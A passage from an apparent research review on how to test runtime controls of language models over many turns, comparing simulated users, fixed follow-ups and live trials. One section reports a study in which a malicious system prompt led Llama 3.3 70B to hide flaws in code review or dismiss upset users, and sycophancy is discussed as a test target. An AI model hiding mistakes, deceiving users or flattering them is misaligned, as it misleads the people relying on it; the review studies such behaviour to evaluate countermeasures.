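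These correlations may not carry over to tests of runtime control. The nine assistants ranged from small models to GPT-4o, whereas a test of control compares one model with and without the control, and the difference is usually smaller. In the document task, people rated all the models about equally except the two Phi-3 models, so much of the correlation may depend on those two weaker models. The team also used the same conversations to pick the best of several profile designs, which probably raised the correlations a little.

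*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones, using 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four turns on one task. Seven simulators attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Most simulated users wrote more than the real ones, made fewer language errors, revealed more about themselves and praised the assistant much more. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. As a simulator, GPT-5.2 averaged 659 words when given a generic description of the user and 2,102 when given one tailored to the task.

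UserLM was the most realistic overall. To match the real users' mix of feedback, 7% of its feedback labels would have to change, compared with 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-5.2. But it wrote only 90 words per conversation, partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice to limit messages to 25 words. It was also trained on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations. In discussions of job applications, its messages left out the former clients and colleagues that real applicants mention.

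Part of the gap in praise may also arise because most of the real users were talking to models from 2023 and 2024, which gave them more to complain about than GPT-4o-mini gave the simulated users. This is another case of the original problem, that users' messages depend on the assistant they talk to. The difference in assistants can't explain the differences between simulators, because all seven talked to the same one.

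Simulated users who praise too much and object too little would distort many tests of control. If the user accepts the first suggestion, the model rarely has a chance to give in to pushback, so the test shows little about whether a control prevents sycophancy. A control that makes replies blunt or repetitive could also look better than it is if the simulated user thanks the assistant anyway.

### When a label already contains the outcome

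A simulator can reproduce the recorded conversations well and still react wrongly to a new assistant. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens with a common training method. Researchers have a model give each finished conversation a label, such as "easily frustrated" or "books a flight", and then train the simulator to write the user's messages given that label. But the label partly reflects how the old assistant behaved. If that assistant gave poor answers, some users will be labelled "easily frustrated" as a result. Given this label, the simulator will sound frustrated even when a new assistant answers well.

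Their simplest example is a shopping assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. In the recorded data, the assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase and are labelled that way. If a new assistant always recommended the second item, real customers would buy 80% of the time. But half of the simulated customers are labelled as buying and half as leaving, and they follow those labels whatever the assistant recommends, so the simulated purchase rate stays at 50%.

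The theorem gives the size of the error for any conversation. Let z be the label. The conversation's probability in the simulation, divided by its true probability, is the average over its possible labels of

∏ P(z | history, user's message) / P(z | history, user's message, assistant's reply).

The product has one factor for each turn, which is the label's probability before the assistant's reply divided by its probability after the reply. Both probabilities come from the recorded data. If the replies have no influence on the label, every factor is 1 and this bias disappears. In the shopping example, the "purchase" label had a probability of 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the better item was recommended, so the factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the true purchase rate of 80% by 0.625 gives the simulated 50%.

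A test for sycophancy could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the label for the recorded conversation says that the woman ends up convinced her brother doesn't care about her. The old assistant's agreement helped convince her. But the simulated woman will move towards that belief whatever the controlled assistant writes, so the control will appear to have little effect on users.

A second theorem concerns the weights needed to correct simulated conversations so that they represent real ones with the new assistant. If the label's influence adds a relative variance of at least η at each turn, the variance of these weights after T turns is at least

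(1 + η)ᵀ − 1.

With η = 0.1, this is about 1.6 after 10 turns and 5.7 after 20. Conversations therefore become harder to correct as they get longer, even if the simulator writes perfectly natural messages.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to limit the label to what was true before the conversation, such as the user's knowledge or patience. The second is to have the simulator update the user's state at every turn, using only the conversation so far. The third is to give the simulator a description of the assistant it is talking to. A tester could provide the wording of a new system prompt or a short summary of how a steered model behaves.

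The team tested the last two remedies on shoe-shopping conversations between people and assistants with different styles. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them on conversations with four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message, the standard simulator wrote 25.4, and the simulator with both remedies wrote 11.8. In conversations of six or more turns, the standard simulator's total word count varied about seven times as much as real users' did, while the total for the simulator with both remedies varied about as much as real users' did.

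The gains on WildChat were less consistent. Real conversations averaged 4.3 turns, compared with 7.4 for a simulator trained on summaries of how each conversation went and 4.8 for one that updated the user's state. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, while the two simulators did so in only 29% and 30%, so avoiding the bias from labels doesn't make a simulator realistic in other ways.

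The proof also suggests that UserLM may be biased, because GPT-4o wrote UserLM's summaries after reading whole conversations. The bias may be small for a general summary such as "wants advice about a family quarrel", which depends little on the assistant's replies. But a summary that mentioned cutting off a brother would include part of the outcome. SimulatorArena's profiles also come from complete conversations, so a trait such as "often asks for clarification" may partly reflect an assistant that explained things badly.

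### A test with a better and a worse agent

Comparing simulated messages with recorded ones can't detect this kind of bias, because the recorded user was responding to the old assistant. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead tests simulators by changing the assistant. It uses 89 recorded coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent did, such as saving a change too early. It runs each task with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions the user objected to and one told to avoid them. A simulator that reacts as the user would should usually favour the second agent.

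Their simulator works from a list of the user's requests, what would satisfy each one and what prompted it. After each agent turn, a language model checks which requests the agent has met and which have become relevant. It then writes the next message in the user's style. If the original user complained that the agent saved too early, the simulator complains only if the new agent does the same.

The score combines how many of the user's goals the agent met with how few messages the user had to send. With this simulator, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest, for a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With a simulator that could only choose when to send the recorded messages, the win rate was 55.6%, not clearly better than chance. That simulator mostly either accepted whatever the agent did or told the agent to continue. With two other simulators,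 which worked from lists of goals, the win rates were 50.6% and 55.1%.

The two agents differed only in their instructions, so this is close to a test of runtime control. Three of the four simulator designs could not reliably detect the difference. The correct win rate is unknown, because avoiding one mistake doesn't guarantee a better session. Testers could still use the same idea to validate a simulator, by running it with one control known to be helpful and another known to be harmful and checking that the results differ in the right direction.

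In about half of its sessions, the simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested. It also can't invent a request that the new agent's work might have inspired, because it uses only what appears in the record. In a separate study, 16 developers read simulated versions of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

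### Steering in simulated conversations

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test steering over several turns. A malicious system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B either to hide a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to dismiss an upset user. The researchers tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the same model played the user, for five turns in each of 20 honesty scenarios and ten turns in each of 40 conversations with an upset user.

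One method steered every token by the same amount. The other two steered only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad replies. All three restored the desired behaviour throughout the conversations, and the model was nearly as honest as it was with a system prompt instructing it to be truthful. But uniform steering produced the most repeated text, and in the conversations with upset users its replies became less coherent over the ten turns. Replies from the two selective methods stayed coherent.

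The repetition is consistent with the results for mean-difference steering in the 20-turn test, although the models and target behaviours differed. A judge who sees one reply at a time could miss the problem, since a sentence that is fluent and appropriate the first time can be irritating the fourth. Herbster and colleagues therefore counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn. This count rises as any conversation gets longer, so they compared it with the count for unsteered conversations of the same length.

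Like the earlier jailbreak tests of capping, the study doesn't compare steering with a protective instruction. The simulated user is also a weak test of how people would react to repetition, since a chat model playing a user may politely continue the conversation.

Using several simulators can show whether a result depends on how one model plays the user. Lu and colleagues had three models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. With all three, the assistants drifted furthest from their normal persona in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and changed little in coding and writing. This agreement makes it less likely that one simulator caused the pattern, but chat models may all play users unrealistically in the same ways. Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with people.

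### Testing with live participants

The live trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* used steering to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with the people talking to it. Researchers can't fully measure the effects from transcripts, because attachment and well-being are states of the person and may develop over many conversations. A simulated user could say it felt attached, but its answer would reflect the simulator's training.

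In a live trial, participants can change the behaviour researchers are trying to hold constant. A participant talking to a relationship-seeking model may ask it to chat less. If the behaviour was set by a system prompt, the model may comply, which would make the conditions more alike. Steering acts outside the text, so such requests may affect it less. That persistence could be a fault in a product, where users usually expect such requests to work.

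People who dislike the controlled replies may leave early. If a tester compares only conversations that reach the tenth turn, the two groups may no longer be similar, even if the tester assigned people at random. The analysis should include everyone who started and treat conversation length as an outcome.

Outside researchers can study some real user reactions without running a trial, because Tennenholtz and colleagues released shoe-shopping data that includes people's conversations with assistants under different system prompts. Users refined their requests more often with a terse assistant than with a verbose, academic one (41.3% against 31.7%). This suggests that an instruction about style can change what users do next, although the data covers only one kind of task.

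### Choosing a test

The four approaches suit different questions. The costs for simulated and live users come from a study by Dou and colleagues, in which conversations with people averaged more than 20 minutes.

| Approach | Question it suits | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending recorded messages | Does the control hold up under the same pressure? | One new reply per turn | Messages may not fit the new replies |
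| Fixed follow-ups | Does the control fade or damage later replies? | One new reply per turn | The user never reacts |
| Simulated users | Which controls deserve a live test? | About $0.10 per conversation | Reactions may be too smooth, or biased by labels |
| Live people | How does the control affect what users do and feel? | About $5 to $7 per conversation | Dropout, and participants unlike ordinary users |

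Detecting a fall in failures from 5% to 3.5% would take 2,800 conversations per group. At Dou and colleagues' prices for the mathematics task, these would cost about $30,000 with paid participants and $500 with simulated ones. A tester could therefore use fixed follow-ups to reject controls that break down over time, then use two or more simulators to compare the rest. A live trial could then compare only the best control with no control.

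Testers can also use the live trial to check the simulators. If the control reduces failures by 10 points among real users and by 9 among simulated ones, the simulator is probably good enough for comparing similar controls on similar tasks. If the simulated reduction is only 2 points, the tester should look at what real users wrote after the first reply that the control changed, because from then on the simulated conversations depend on a guess about how users would respond.
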